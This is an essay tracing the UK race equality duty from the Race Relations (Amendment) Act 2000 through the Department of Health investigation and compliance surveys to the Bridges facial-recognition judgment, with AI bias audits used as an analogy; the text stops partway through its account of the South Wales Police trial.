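# From the Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000 to AI Audits: A Duty to Show That Anti-Discrimination Procedures Work

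## What the 2000 Act required public bodies to show

The Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000 is a British statute that gave public bodies a positive duty, meaning a legal duty to act against discrimination without waiting for someone to complain. It amended the Race Relations Act 1976, received royal assent on 30 November 2000 and came into force in April 2001. The Home Secretary then used powers in the Act to make regulations requiring government departments, councils, health trusts, police forces and many other bodies to assess, monitor and publish the effects of their policies on different racial groups. Later summaries of the law describe it more strongly, as requiring public bodies to show that their procedures for preventing race discrimination were effective.

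A similar obligation would be useful now that organisations let software score, rank and reject people. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants, and its managers interview only the top fifty for each shop. The software company is the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the supermarket is the deployer, which uses it to make or inform decisions about people. A rejected applicant receives an email and no other information. Anyone outside the two companies who wants to know whether the program passes over Black applicants more often than white ones needs audit evidence, meaning test results, monitoring data and records that let an outsider check whether the system treats groups differently and what the companies did about it. Neither company has much reason to create this evidence or share it unless the law requires it. The 2000 Act was an attempt to make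 public bodies create and publish comparable evidence about their own policies.

### The Lawrence inquiry and the limits of complaint

On 22 April 1993 a gang of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, an 18-year-old student, to death at a bus stop in south-east London because he was Black. The police investigation produced no convictions, and in July 1997 the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir William Macpherson, to hold a public inquiry. Straw presented the inquiry's report to the Commons on 24 February 1999 (Hansard). Macpherson found that professional incompetence, a failure of leadership and "institutional racism" had marred the investigation. He defined institutional racism as an organisation's collective failure to give people "an appropriate and professional service" because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. On this definition an organisation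 can fail people through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness, and racist stereotyping" even if few of its staff hold racist views. Macpherson also found the problem well beyond the police. In *The Stephen Lawrence Inquiry Report*, Cohen (2019), a former head of legal policy at the Commission for Racial Equality, recalls Macpherson's demand that every institution examine both its policies and their outcomes.

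Before the 2000 Act, the law gave institutions little reason to show that their anti-discrimination procedures worked. Under the Race Relations Act 1976, victims of discrimination could sue for damages in an employment tribunal or county court. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that oversaw the Act, could investigate organisations and issue notices against unlawful practices, but only in the fields the Act covered, which excluded law enforcement and immigration control. The trade magazine Personnel Today, in *The public sector must have policies promoting racial equality*, called the unamended Act "almost entirely negative" because it forbade certain behaviour and penalised people who broke the rule.

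Individual claims are a poor way to address institutional failings because the evidence lies in a pattern that no single claimant can see. Lord Cope of Berkeley, who spoke for the Conservatives when the Bill reached the Lords, made this point about police stops on 14 December 1999 (Hansard). He said that no constable tells a man he is stopping him for being Black, and that what matters is the overall pattern. According to the figures he cited for England and Wales in 1998–99, about 865,000 of just over a million stops were of white people, 95,000 of Black people and 51,000 of Asian people, and 11, 13 and 12 per cent respectively ended in arrest. Cope found this "somewhat reassuring". The arrest rates do suggest that officers had similar grounds for stopping each group, but they don't show whether officers stopped Black people out of proportion to their share of the population. That requires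 comparing stops with population figures, and a person complaining about one stop would not have the data for either comparison.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In the same debate, the minister Lord Bassam of Brighton explained that direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another, here on racial grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies the same requirement to everyone but a considerably smaller proportion of one group can meet it. This is unlawful unless the organisation can justify the requirement. The supermarket would discriminate directly if it had its program mark down applicants with African surnames. If the program instead favoured applicants living within two miles of the shop, everyone would face the same rule, but in a town where few Black families live near the shop, it would shut most of them out. The supermarket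 would then have to justify the rule.

The Bill that Bassam introduced banned only direct discrimination and victimisation in the newly covered public functions. He argued that a wider ban would open almost any policy to challenge, because racial groups differ in age profile and where they live, so any rule based on age or region affects them differently. At first, the government wanted public authorities to consult the people affected by a proposal and monitor its effects so that they could correct unjustifiable results, rather than be legally liable for indirect discrimination. It planned to introduce a positive duty to do this when parliamentary time allowed.

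Lord Lester of Herne Hill, an architect of the 1976 Act, objected that a bank or building society already had to justify its indirectly discriminatory practices, while the police, the Inland Revenue and the immigration service would not have to. He and the Commission for Racial Equality won the argument. By 26 January 2000, according to a written answer in Hansard, the government had agreed to extend the ban to indirect discrimination and to put the positive duty into the Bill itself. Section 19B of the final Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to discriminate, directly or indirectly, in any of its functions, and a victim can sue. Section 71 separately contains the positive duty, and complying with it is no defence to a claim under section 19B.

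### The general duty

Section 71(1), as substituted by the *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000*, imposed a general duty on every body listed in Schedule 1A. In all their functions, these bodies had to "have due regard" to three aims: ending unlawful race discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity, and encouraging different racial groups to get on well together. The earlier section 71 had applied only to local authorities. The new list included central government, the National Health Service, schools and universities, and the police and fire services. Bodies carrying out immigration and nationality functions were exempt from the equality of opportunity part in those functions because, according to the *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, immigration policy by its nature denies some nationalities opportunities that it offers to others.

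The barrister Karon Monaghan described the change as a move away from "a fault-based scheme" in a textbook passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, a 2020 case about police facial recognition. Under the old law, liability fell on those whom a claimant could show had committed an unlawful act, while the new duty applied to an authority whether or not anyone had done anything wrong. Baroness Scotland, a Home Office minister, told the Lords in an answer that the duty required authorities to try to avoid unlawful discrimination before it occurred (Hansard, 8 September 2003).

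A duty in such general terms leaves a public body to work out for itself what to do. Section 71(2) therefore let the Home Secretary impose more concrete duties, known as the specific duties, by order "for the purpose of ensuring the better performance" of the general one.

### The 2001 Order

*The Race Relations Act 1976 (Statutory Duties) Order 2001* came into force on 3 December 2001 and gave public bodies until 31 May 2002 to comply. Its central requirement, in article 2, was a published Race Equality Scheme showing how the body intended to meet its duties. Each scheme had to list the functions and policies, including proposed ones, that the body had assessed as relevant to the general duty, and the body had to review that list at least every three years. The scheme also had to state the body's arrangements for:

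- assessing, and consulting on, the likely impact of proposed policies on race equality;
- monitoring its policies for any adverse impact;
- publishing the results of the assessments, the consultation and the monitoring;
- giving the public access to its information and services;
- training its staff in the duties.

EOR's *Race Relations (Amendment) Act*, a guide for employers and their lawyers, reports an example given by Paddy Tipping, a junior minister. In his example, a council that runs a meals-on-wheels service should consult the whole community about the food, adopt a policy, and then measure whether Black and Asian residents take up the meals. If they do not, the council should find out why. Low take-up could indicate a problem even if nothing in the service was hostile to anyone.

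Article 3 set separate duties for schools, colleges and universities. They had to write a race equality policy instead of a scheme, and to assess and monitor the impact of all their policies on different racial groups. Schools had to look in particular at pupils' attainment, and colleges and universities at the admission and progress of students and the recruitment and careers of staff. Article 3 required a school to assess the impact of its policies, whereas article 2 required a government department to publish a scheme stating its arrangements for doing so. This difference affected how much each body had to prove, because article 2, read literally, bound a department more firmly to publish its plan than to carry it out.

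Article 5 dealt with public bodies as employers. Most bodies on the Schedule 1A list had to count, by racial group, their staff in post and the people who applied for jobs, training and promotion. Those with at least 150 full-time staff also had to count who received training, who gained or lost from performance assessments, who was involved in grievance or disciplinary procedures, and who left. They had to publish the results every year. This was new work for many bodies. While the legislation was under discussion, a Commission spokesman told Personnel Today, in *Changes in racial equality regulations could transform public sector HR*, that half of public sector organisations, perhaps more, did no monitoring of any sort. Article 5 does not list appointments, so a body could publish every required figure without showing what share of each racial group's applicants it had hired.

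The Order imposed different duties on different bodies. Parish councils and dozens of small advisory committees, on subjects from pesticides to war pensions, did not have to monitor their workforces, and only the bodies in the Order's first schedule had to publish schemes. The Act allowed this variation because, according to the Explanatory Notes, it might be inappropriate to ask as much of a small authority as of a major department of state.

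### The code, the notices and the courts

Section 71C let the Commission for Racial Equality issue codes of practice on both kinds of duty. The Commission had to consult on a draft and send it to the Home Secretary, who laid it before Parliament if he approved it. Either House then had forty days to block it. Breaking the code did not in itself make a body liable. But a court had to take into account any relevant provision of the code, so a body that departed from it could expect to have to explain why.

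Sections 71D and 71E set out how the specific duties were enforced. If the Commission was satisfied that a body had failed in one of these duties, it could serve a compliance notice requiring the body to perform the duty and to tell the Commission within 28 days what steps it was taking. In the notice, the Commission could also demand other written information reasonably needed "to verify that the duty has been complied with", with a deadline of up to three months, but it could not demand anything that a court could not compel a party to produce in civil proceedings. If the body withheld the information, or seemed likely to, the Commission could ask a county court (in Scotland, a sheriff court) to order its release. If the body had still not performed the duty three months after the notice, the Commission could ask for an order to perform it. Section 71E(4) made these the only sanctions for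 breaching a specific duty, and neither section provides for fines or compensation.

The Commission could not use compliance notices to enforce the general duty. If a council had a faultless scheme but closed an advice centre used mainly by Bangladeshi families without considering race equality, the Commission could not serve a notice about the closure. Someone had to challenge it through judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Claimants did much of the enforcement that the Commission and Home Office officials had expected from inspectorates such as Ofsted and the National Audit Office, which according to Cohen never fully took on the role.

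One of them was Diana Elias. Born in Hong Kong in 1924, she was a British subject whom the Japanese had interned during the war. The Ministry of Defence refused her compensation because she lacked what her solicitor called "a blood link to the UK". According to the Law Gazette (2021), she had written to the ministry many times calling the scheme racist, and several solicitors turned her away before one took the case. She won in the Court of Appeal in 2006, where Lady Justice Arden said the clear purpose of section 71 was to make public bodies think about race discrimination before they adopt a policy. The duty was therefore enforceable, but enforcement still depended on a determined individual with a lawyer, which was the weakness in the older law that the duty was meant to fix.

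### Where "demonstrate" comes from

Neither the Act nor the Order expressly requires a public body to demonstrate that its procedures against discrimination are effective. That wording is a later summary of what the general duty, the specific duties and the compliance notices did together. The texts firmly support some parts of the summary but give very little support to others. In the table, section numbers refer to the 1976 Act as amended, and article numbers refer to the 2001 Order.

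| Part of the summary | Provision | What a body had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Have procedures against discrimination | Section 71(1); article 2(1) | Have due regard to the statutory aims; publish a scheme showing how it would do so |
| Find out how policies affect racial groups | Article 2(2)(b)(i)–(ii); article 3 | State arrangements for impact assessment and monitoring; in education, carry them out |
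| Let the public see the results | Article 2(2)(b)(iii); articles 3(5) and 5(3) | State arrangements for publishing results; publish monitoring annually in education and employment |
| Answer to a regulator | Sections 71D and 71E | Report the steps taken; supply information to verify compliance |
| Show that the procedures work | None | Nothing beyond the duties above |

The word "verify" in section 71D comes closest to a duty to show that procedures work, but the Commission could verify only compliance with the Order. Suppose a housing department monitored its lettings, found that Black families waited twice as long as white families, and published the finding. It would have fully met its specific duties. Whether it then had to do anything about the waiting times depended on the ban on discrimination in section 19B and on the meaning of "due regard" in the general duty.

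### Due regard

Due regard means conscious, informed consideration before and during a decision. Judges defined the standard case by case, and later courts most often repeat the summary in *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, decided in December 2008. In that case, a retired disabled woman without a car challenged the closure of the rural post office she relied on. She invoked the disability duty, which Parliament had modelled on the race duty and which also required "due regard".

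Lord Justice Aikens drew six principles from the earlier cases. The person making the decision must know that the duty exists. She must attend to it before and while she considers the policy, so an assessment that officials write afterwards to defend a settled decision comes too late. She must do so "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", so ticking boxes is not enough. She cannot delegate the duty. The duty continues after the policy starts. It is good practice to keep records.

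Aikens did not make record-keeping a legal requirement. But the equality network Equally Ours, summarising *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, notes that an authority without records will find it hard to persuade a court that it performed the duty. Public bodies are therefore under pressure to produce evidence partly because they may have to defend their decisions before a judge.

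In *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, Andrews (2014) rejected the government's argument that a minister need only reasonably believe that she has enough information. The court decides whether the information was adequate, and the minister's belief is no defence if it was not. The same judgment collects limits that other judges have set on this duty. Decision-makers need not investigate for ever, or analyse a policy as a barrister would in court. They also need not always produce numbers. When the government capped increases in housing benefit, its impact assessment explained why nobody could estimate how the losses would fall on different groups, and the Court of Appeal held that the lack of figures was not a breach. Under that ruling, due regard does not carry a general obligation to run statistical tests, though the circumstances could create one where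 testing is feasible and the risk is serious.

The duty does not guarantee a particular outcome, as the litigation that led to *Aspinall* shows. The Independent Living Fund paid about 18,000 severely disabled people, typically £450 to £500 a week, towards the cost of living in their own homes. In December 2012 a minister decided to close it. The Court of Appeal quashed her decision in *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013) because no evidence showed that she had consciously considered what the statute required. Her successor reconsidered the matter with fuller papers and in March 2014 decided to close the fund. The claimants challenged that decision in *Aspinall* and lost. Andrews explained that once a minister has given the equality consequences proper attention, he decides how much weight to give them, and a judge may not intervene merely because she would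 have weighed them differently.

The claimants gained little from two rounds of litigation. The Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* defended such duties, reasoning that good processes are more likely to produce better-informed decisions and that they make public authorities accountable whatever the result. This is a fair argument that the duty produces evidence, but a weaker one that it produces equality.

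### The Equality Act 2010 and the thinner duties of 2011

Parliament created similar duties for disability and sex, then merged them with the race duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, which took effect in April 2011. Public bodies still had to have due regard to the duty's aims, which became eliminating discrimination, harassment and victimisation, advancing equality of opportunity, and fostering good relations. The duty now covered eight protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation.

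Section 149(2) also extended the duty to private bodies. Under the 2000 Act, a private company performing a public function was subject to the ban on discrimination but owed the general duty only if it was listed in Schedule 1A. Since 2011, anyone who exercises public functions must have due regard when exercising them. This covers a company that runs a prison under contract, but not a supermarket choosing its shelf-stackers. A software company would probably not be covered merely for selling a ranking program to a council, because deciding remains the council's function.

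As the general duty grew, the coalition government reduced the specific duties for England and for non-devolved bodies to two. A public body had to publish information each year demonstrating its compliance with the equality duty, and set one or more specific, measurable objectives at least every four years. The law of 2000 and 2001 had not expressly required bodies to demonstrate compliance, but the duty they now had to show they had met was still only a duty to consider. The Race Equality Scheme disappeared, and with it the express requirements to set out arrangements for assessing proposed policies, monitoring for adverse impact and training staff. According to Cohen, most authorities saw the shorter list as a deliberate downgrading. Between 2011 and 2017 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had taken over from the Commission for Racial Equality, never used its statutory powers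 to enforce the duty. It did ask for a statutory code like the one its predecessor had issued. Its chair, Onora O'Neill, argued in Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog calls for statutory code for public sector equality duty* that courts give a code far more weight than guidance.

In November 2012 the Prime Minister, David Cameron, told a business audience that he was "calling time" on equality impact assessments, which he included in the "bureaucratic nonsense" of government, but section 149 of the 2010 Act did not change. A year later, in the Independent Living Fund case, Lord Justice McCombe held that the Act placed "a heavy burden upon public authorities" to perform the duty and to have evidence that they had done so. He warned that a decision-maker who could not show a structured attempt to examine the equality issues would probably have difficulty if someone challenged the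 decision.

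## The Department of Health investigation and the duty's record, 2002 to 2007

Courts examine only the decisions that somebody challenges, so learning how a public body treated the race duty in its everyday work meant reading its schemes, forms and training records and questioning its officials. The Commission for Racial Equality, the race equality regulator, did this at the Department of Health, which set health and social care policy for England. According to the Commission's *Report of Formal Investigation into the Department of Health*, dated September 2007, the department published its first Race Equality Scheme in May 2002, when the law required it. It did not publish a race equality impact assessment, a written analysis of how a policy is likely to affect different groups, until November 2006.

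The Commission began auditing Whitehall departments in 2005 because they set national policy and sponsor other public bodies. In April that year it told the Department that its scheme, by then almost three years old, did not comply with the law, and explained what was missing. The replacement scheme still lacked proper arrangements for assessing new policies. The Commission then chose the Department for a formal investigation because it was one of the worst performers in Whitehall. The Commission could have issued a compliance notice over the defective scheme, but it wanted to find out why the Department had failed.

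### Twenty-nine policies and no full assessments

In December 2005 the MP Keith Vaz asked how many race equality impact assessments the Department had carried out. A health minister answered that officials had considered the race impact of 29 policies between April 2004 and March 2005, had found that none needed a full assessment, and had completed no assessments since.

Officials call this step screening, a quick check on whether a policy needs a full assessment. A large department cannot study every minor decision in depth, so some screening makes sense. The danger is that the people who would have to do the assessment also decide whether it is necessary.

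The Department had screened the 29 policies as part of its regulatory impact assessments, which were designed to measure what new laws would cost businesses. The Commission accepted that officials could assess race equality this way if they were as thorough as in a separate assessment. But the selection of regulatory assessments it read mentioned race equality briefly or not at all. In the one for the Health Bill of October 2005, which proposed major changes in public health, officials considered ethnic minorities only as owners of pharmacies.

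In April 2005 the Department issued a two-page screening form of its own. It asked officials whether there was:

- any evidence that some groups participated or took up a service more or less than others;
- any evidence that groups had different needs, experiences or priorities in relation to the policy;
- any sign from consultation that such policies created problems specific to one group.

An official can answer each of these closed questions with a yes or a no, and if all three answers are no, no assessment follows. The Commission thought that busy officials would be tempted to answer no to avoid the extra work. Even a conscientious official could wrongly clear a policy, because the questions ask whether evidence exists. Someone who has no data can honestly answer no, so the policy passes because the data is missing. The supermarket with the ranking program could pass the same test if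 nobody had compared its rejection rates for Black and white applicants. The Commission wanted open questions, which would make officials set out the evidence behind a decision not to assess.

The form was introduced too late to have affected what happened to the 29 policies, and the Department never checked whether its policy teams used it. But a revised version in November 2006 still relied on closed questions, and the Commission concluded that it would continue to filter out policies that needed a full assessment.

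Few officials knew what the law required. In late 2002 the Department held three briefing sessions of about twenty minutes each for its 248 branch heads. Twenty-six people came, some of them junior to branch heads. About 90 per cent of staff attended a general diversity course or a race equality workshop, but an internal note called the diversity course "a lost opportunity" because the trainers had reportedly not discussed the race equality legislation. No manager was responsible for making sure that teams carried out assessments. Officials told the investigators that a reorganisation in 2004–05 had been disruptive and that the Department had concentrated on the performance of NHS trusts. The Commission accepted that a reorganisation could delay the work, but not that it could explain why the work had almost stopped.

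### The Department's defence

The Department denied that it had broken the law. In March 2007 it argued that it could comply with the general duty to have due regard to race equality without meeting the specific duties on schemes and assessments. It also questioned whether the Commission had the power to investigate a breach of the duty, and proposed a negotiated agreement instead. The Commission declined but narrowed the investigation to three policies, and the Department agreed to cooperate.

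The argument about the two kinds of duty has some merit, because an official can think carefully about race equality without filling in a form. But a department that relies on this argument needs some other record of what it considered, and the Department of Health had little record of this for two of the three policies.

*Independence, Well-being and Choice* was a 2005 consultation paper on adult social care. The Department said it had met its duty mainly by consulting widely. However, it had not systematically recorded the ethnicity of the people it consulted, and its regulatory assessment did not mention race equality. Officials had assumed more responsive services would benefit everyone.

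The paper fed into a 2006 White Paper, *Our Health, Our Care, Our Say*, for which the Department made more effort. It invited 125,000 people to consultation events, targeted areas with large ethnic minority populations, and gave race equality three pages in the regulatory assessment. But it left the full assessment to the evaluation of pilot schemes, whose results were not due until March 2008. When the investigators asked whether officials had considered assessing the pilots beforehand, one replied that they couldn't, because "no-one has done individual budgets before". (Individual budgets were sums that people could use to arrange their own care.)

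This official was right that nobody can measure a policy's effects before it starts, but officials can still ask which groups might struggle to use a new service. The Commission pointed to existing research on how choice in public services affects different people. It also noted that a pilot can affect thousands of people, so waiting for its results means finding out about any discrimination after it has happened.

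### The Mental Health Bill

The third policy was a Bill to amend the Mental Health Act 1983, and the Department did publish an assessment of it. The Bill broadened the definition of mental illness and introduced supervised treatment in the community. Race was plainly relevant. A census of mental health inpatients in March 2006 found that men it classed as "Other Black" were 18 times as likely as average to be admitted. Patients from the three Black groups it counted were 35 to 53 per cent less likely to have been referred by a GP.

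In its annual report for 2005, the Commission for Racial Equality (2006) counted the Bill as a success for the duty, because the Department had delayed an earlier draft after the Commission intervened, partly to allow time for a full assessment. The Department abandoned that draft in March 2006. It published the assessment of the new Bill on 16 November 2006, the day it introduced the Bill in the House of Lords, so outsiders had no time to comment before the Bill reached Parliament.

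The Commission for Racial Equality found that the Department's assessment had not examined how the existing Act affected different groups, so the Department had no baseline for judging the changes. The assessment also used no data from mental health services. Most seriously, the Department had identified several ways the Bill might harm ethnic minorities and then done nothing about them. The Commission concluded that producing an assessment is "meaningless" if the authority does not address the adverse impact it finds.

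The Commission said that a department must remove any part of a policy that harms an ethnic group, or at least reduce the harm. This is stricter than due regard, which doesn't guarantee any result. But the Commission also found no data or reasoned argument to justify the harm. No court tested the Commission's conclusions.

By June 2007 the Department had published four schemes, and the Commission had judged all four non-compliant. It considered the third, from December 2006, worse than the second. The Commission recommended a compliance notice more than five years after the specific duties took effect. It closed on 28 September 2007, leaving its successor to make sure that the Department acted on the findings.

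### Surveys of compliance

Other public bodies did better than the Department of Health, though how much better depends on who assessed them and what they measured. In the largest study, which covered the duty's first year, the Commission hired the diversity consultants Schneider-Ross to send questionnaires to public bodies and compare a random sample of 143 published schemes and policies with the Commission's code and guidance. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2003), the survey covered 3,338 public authorities and educational institutions. Local government did best, with about a third of councils on track, a third with good foundations, and a third needing to do more to comply. The police and probation services were also strong, and schools were the weakest sector. Personnel Today reported in *Racial equality wake-up call for the public sector* that, across all sectors, 30 per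 cent of authorities had set no targets for improving race equality and one in ten organisations had done nothing to comply.

Lawyers who compared schemes with the law were more critical. The law firm Field Fisher Waterhouse and the barrister Henrietta Hill reviewed 100 public bodies ten months after the deadline. Personnel Today reported that 14 per cent of the schemes were unavailable and that 96 per cent of the available ones fell below the legal minimum. An official of the association for NHS personnel managers said he was amazed, because race relations were a high priority in the health service. A scheme could fail the legal test over one missing item, but most had a more basic fault. More than 90 per cent failed to identify the body's functions or policies, and the rest of a scheme depended on the list of relevant ones.

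Whitehall did badly on both its schemes and its assessments. In early 2005 the Commission for Racial Equality checked the schemes of central departments and of the inspectorates that monitored other public bodies, and found none fully compliant. A year later it announced that 15 departments were failing in their duty to assess new policies. *Whitehall mandarins under fire for disregarding race law duties* (Millar, 2006) published the Commission's count for April 2004 to March 2005. Eight departments had carried out a total of 103 assessments, and the Ministry of Defence had done the most, with 20. Six, including Health and the Treasury, had carried out none, and the entry for the Department for Education and Skills was "impossible to state". The Treasury argued that other departments were responsible for compliance because they implemented most of its policies, but a shared policy would go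 unassessed if every department involved reasoned this way.

In the health service, 83 per cent of the bodies that answered the Schneider-Ross survey said they had a scheme. The Healthcare Commission, the health inspectorate, later looked for the documents themselves at 570 NHS trusts. According to the Commission for Racial Equality's *Annual Report and Accounts 2006/7* (2009), 40 per cent had not published a current scheme, 6 per cent had published data on staff ethnicity, and 4 per cent had published the results of any impact assessment. Some trusts had probably let their first schemes lapse. The comparison also suggests that organisations that volunteer answers to a questionnaire do not represent the rest well.

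The good results for councils, police and probation also need qualifying. Most probation areas had compliant schemes by the end of 2006. But the Commission's formal investigation into police employment, published in 2005, found that no police force carried out all the ethnic monitoring the law required. Many councils measured themselves against the five-level Equality Standard for Local Government. In 2006 the Commission and its sister bodies for sex and disability withdrew their endorsement of it, because only level five reflected full compliance with the equality duties.

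Universities offer the best evidence that outside checks improve the documents. Their funding council had every institution's race equality policy reviewed in 2002. In 2003, consultants from the Office for Public Management (OPM) re-examined 45 that needed more work and found that 17 still fell short. OPM's *Review of progress in race equality* (2004) then looked at 66 institutions, most of them chosen at random. It judged that two-thirds were progressing reasonably or well, about 13 per cent were progressing impressively, and roughly 20 per cent had made limited progress. The consultants relied entirely on what the universities sent them, and warned that a good policy does not always lead to effective action.

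The Commission for Racial Equality also had a poor record. On the day it closed, the Public Interest Research Unit, a research charity, reported that the Commission had completed only five race equality impact assessments in just over six years. None covered its employment policies, although the charity identified 22 that appeared to need one. HRZone's *Commission for Racial Equality breaches race equality employment laws* quotes the report's author, Rupert Harwood, who wondered whether this record had made it harder for the Commission to demand improvements from others.

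### Evidence of less discrimination

All these reviews concern paperwork, and the quality of a body's paperwork does not show whether it treats people equally. To show that the duty reduced discrimination, researchers would need evidence about jobs, services and the use of official powers.

The Audit Commission, which inspected local public services, looked for such evidence in 2004. Its researchers spent three days at each of ten councils, hospital trusts, primary care trusts and police forces, and commissioned a telephone survey of 150 organisations. Safer Communities Scotland's *Effective Intervention Review No. 51* summarises the findings. Two-fifths of the organisations reported poor progress in identifying the outcomes they wanted. When asked about their objectives, most recited the duties in the Act. The successes they mentioned most often were setting up systems, writing a scheme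 and collecting information. The researchers also found that the most confident organisations were not necessarily making the most progress, because some had set themselves easier goals, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask public bodies to rate themselves.

The most favourable findings come from surveys of this kind. For *The Public Sector Equality Duties* (2007), a later Schneider-Ross study, Nathwani, Angoy, McLellan and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,300 public bodies and received 113 replies. Of the respondents, 49 per cent believed that ethnic minority representation in their workforce had improved, 51 per cent saw better community relations, and 32 per cent saw better service outcomes. Most credited the duty at least in part. But fewer than one in eleven bodies replied, and those that had acted on the duty were probably more willing to describe what they had done.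 Almost all respondents had ethnicity data on their staff, but only 73 per cent had it on their service users, and the rest had no obvious way to check whether services had become fairer.

The Commission for Racial Equality reported in 2006 that statistics from the Crown Prosecution Service showed "marked progress towards racial equality in employment". The service had also carried out a detailed impact assessment of its staff appraisal system. The statistics are evidence of a real change in outcomes, but the duty may not have caused it, since the Commission had formally investigated one of the service's branches and had been working with the service since 2003. In the NHS, the Commission's work led to better recording of patients' ethnicity, and from April 2006 GPs had to record it for new patients. The NHS needs these records to check whether it treats patients fairly, though keeping them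 doesn't make treatment fairer.

Police stops show that a service could earn praise for its response to the duty while large ethnic disparities remained in how it used its powers. The police were among the strongest performers in the 2003 survey. Three years later, the Commission for Racial Equality studied stops and searches and found that in much of the north of England and in Wales, officers stopped ethnic minority and white people at about the same rate. In other forces, mostly in the south and east of England, the ratio reached 3 to 1 for Asian people and 10 to 1 for Black people. These ratios do not prove that officers discriminated or that the duty had no effect on the disparities.

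Scottish councils had a similarly mixed record. Hussain and Ishaq (2008), in *Managing race equality in Scottish local councils*, surveyed all 32 by post. Most had started race awareness training and had found ways to engage with ethnic minority communities, but their monitoring of staff was inadequate and their workforces did not reflect the size of the ethnic minority population.

None of these studies had a comparison group. A stronger test would have compared changes in recruitment or promotion at public bodies with changes at similar private employers, which the duty did not cover. There is good evidence that the duty produced schemes, data and some assessments, but without such a comparison, the evidence that it reduced discrimination is weak.

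### The charge of box-ticking

Legal scholars had defended this kind of regulation before anyone could study its results. In *Equality: A New Framework*, their 2000 review of anti-discrimination law, Bob Hepple, Mary Coussey and Tufyal Choudhury argued that rules and penalties alone were a poor way to change institutions. They wanted organisations to examine their own practices, involving employees and service users, and a regulator that would help first and impose sanctions if help failed. Christopher McCrudden has analysed such laws as "reflexive regulation", in which the law prescribes a process of self-examination and leaves the remedy to the organisation. Sandra Fredman argues for positive duties because they place responsibility on the bodies with the power to change things, whether or not those bodies caused the inequality. She has also criticised the due regard standard because a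 body can meet it by considering equality and then doing nothing.

The Commission also could not have examined every authority's policies itself, so the authorities had to do most of the examining. The duty applied to about 43,000 public authorities, and in 2006–07 the Commission had around 260 staff and commissioners for all its work, including more than a thousand requests for help from individuals.

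Critics replied that self-examination turns into box-ticking, in which officials complete forms and change nothing. Many of those who had to carry out the duty at least partly agreed. Half the respondents in the study by Nathwani and colleagues thought the duty focused too much on processes and not enough on improved outcomes. Only 37 per cent had fully implemented impact assessment.

The Government Equalities Office's *Equality Duties* (2009) contains a larger set of complaints, drawn from a Schneider-Ross survey of public bodies about the race, disability and gender duties together. The survey reached more than 3,500 organisations but drew only 174 replies, and the researchers acknowledged that supporters of the duties might have been more likely to respond. Even so, only 53 per cent rated impact assessments effective, the lowest score for any activity, while 81 per cent approved of producing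 schemes. The chief executive of a district council said that the duties were aimed at processes and that "outcomes are irrelevant". Another council wanted to choose no more than ten key policies a year for assessment, saying that the regulators did not understand how many policies a council deals with. Such a limit would save a lot of pointless work, but someone would still have to decide which policies to leave out, and the Department of Health's 29 policies show how that decision can go wrong.

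One defence of the duty, made by the researchers, was that organisations had begun mechanically because the work was new and they were still learning. The deputy principal of a further education college said its early schemes were "very mechanistic" and its action plans too ambitious, but it later learned to concentrate on two or three things that would make a difference. This explanation is plausible for the college, but it doesn't fit the Department of Health, which had five years, detailed advice from the regulator and four attempts at a scheme.

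The same routines can produce information that managers use. At another further education college, the deputy head could see at once how many Black and minority ethnic men were taking construction courses, how many stayed and how many passed. Managers could then find the courses where a group was falling behind and decide what to do. In schools, which lacked that discipline, 48 per cent of the head teachers who responded said they had taken no significant action because they already did well by their pupils, parents and communities. Some may have been right, but good intentions did not prove it, and the researchers pointed out that inequalities in Britain had persisted despite such intentions.

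Supporters of self-regulation can also reply that Britain never properly tried it. Hepple and his co-authors had proposed self-examination backed by a regulator with real sanctions. The Department of Health faced no formal sanction for its first, second or third defective scheme, and the recommendation for a compliance notice came in the month the regulator closed. Universities did improve their policies when their funding council kept asking to see them. That supports the case for stronger enforcement. However, the reviewers were still judging documents, and only a few universities had set numerical targets for staff recruitment or student admissions.

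## The Bridges judgment: police must test facial recognition for bias

The Department of Health cleared policies without data on how they affected different racial groups. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered whether a police force could do much the same with software. The judges held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, even though nobody had shown that its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, because the force had used the software without taking reasonable steps to find out.

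### How live facial recognition works

Police park a van with cameras in a busy street, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. The software converts each face on the watchlist into a set of numbers that describe its features. It does the same for each face it detects in the live video, then compares that face with every face on the list and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an officer.

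An alert therefore means only that the similarity score for two faces is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a wanted man has grown a beard and scores 0.63 against his custody photograph, while a stranger who looks like him scores 0.61. With the threshold at 0.60, the software flags both men. At 0.62 it flags only the wanted man, and at 0.64 it flags neither. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but flags more innocent ones. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police choose their own.

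The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the software wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom it correctly flags. Both can differ between groups even though the police use the same threshold for everyone. If the software is worse at telling Black faces apart, for example, it will give higher similarity scores to pairs of Black strangers, and more Black passers-by will cross the threshold by mistake.

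### The South Wales trial

South Wales Police led the national trials of the technology, using NeoFace Watch software licensed from the Japanese company NEC. Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force deployed it about 50 times, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. After each alert an officer compared the two images, and police approached the person only if that officer thought the images matched. The software immediately deleted the facial data of everyone it did not flag.

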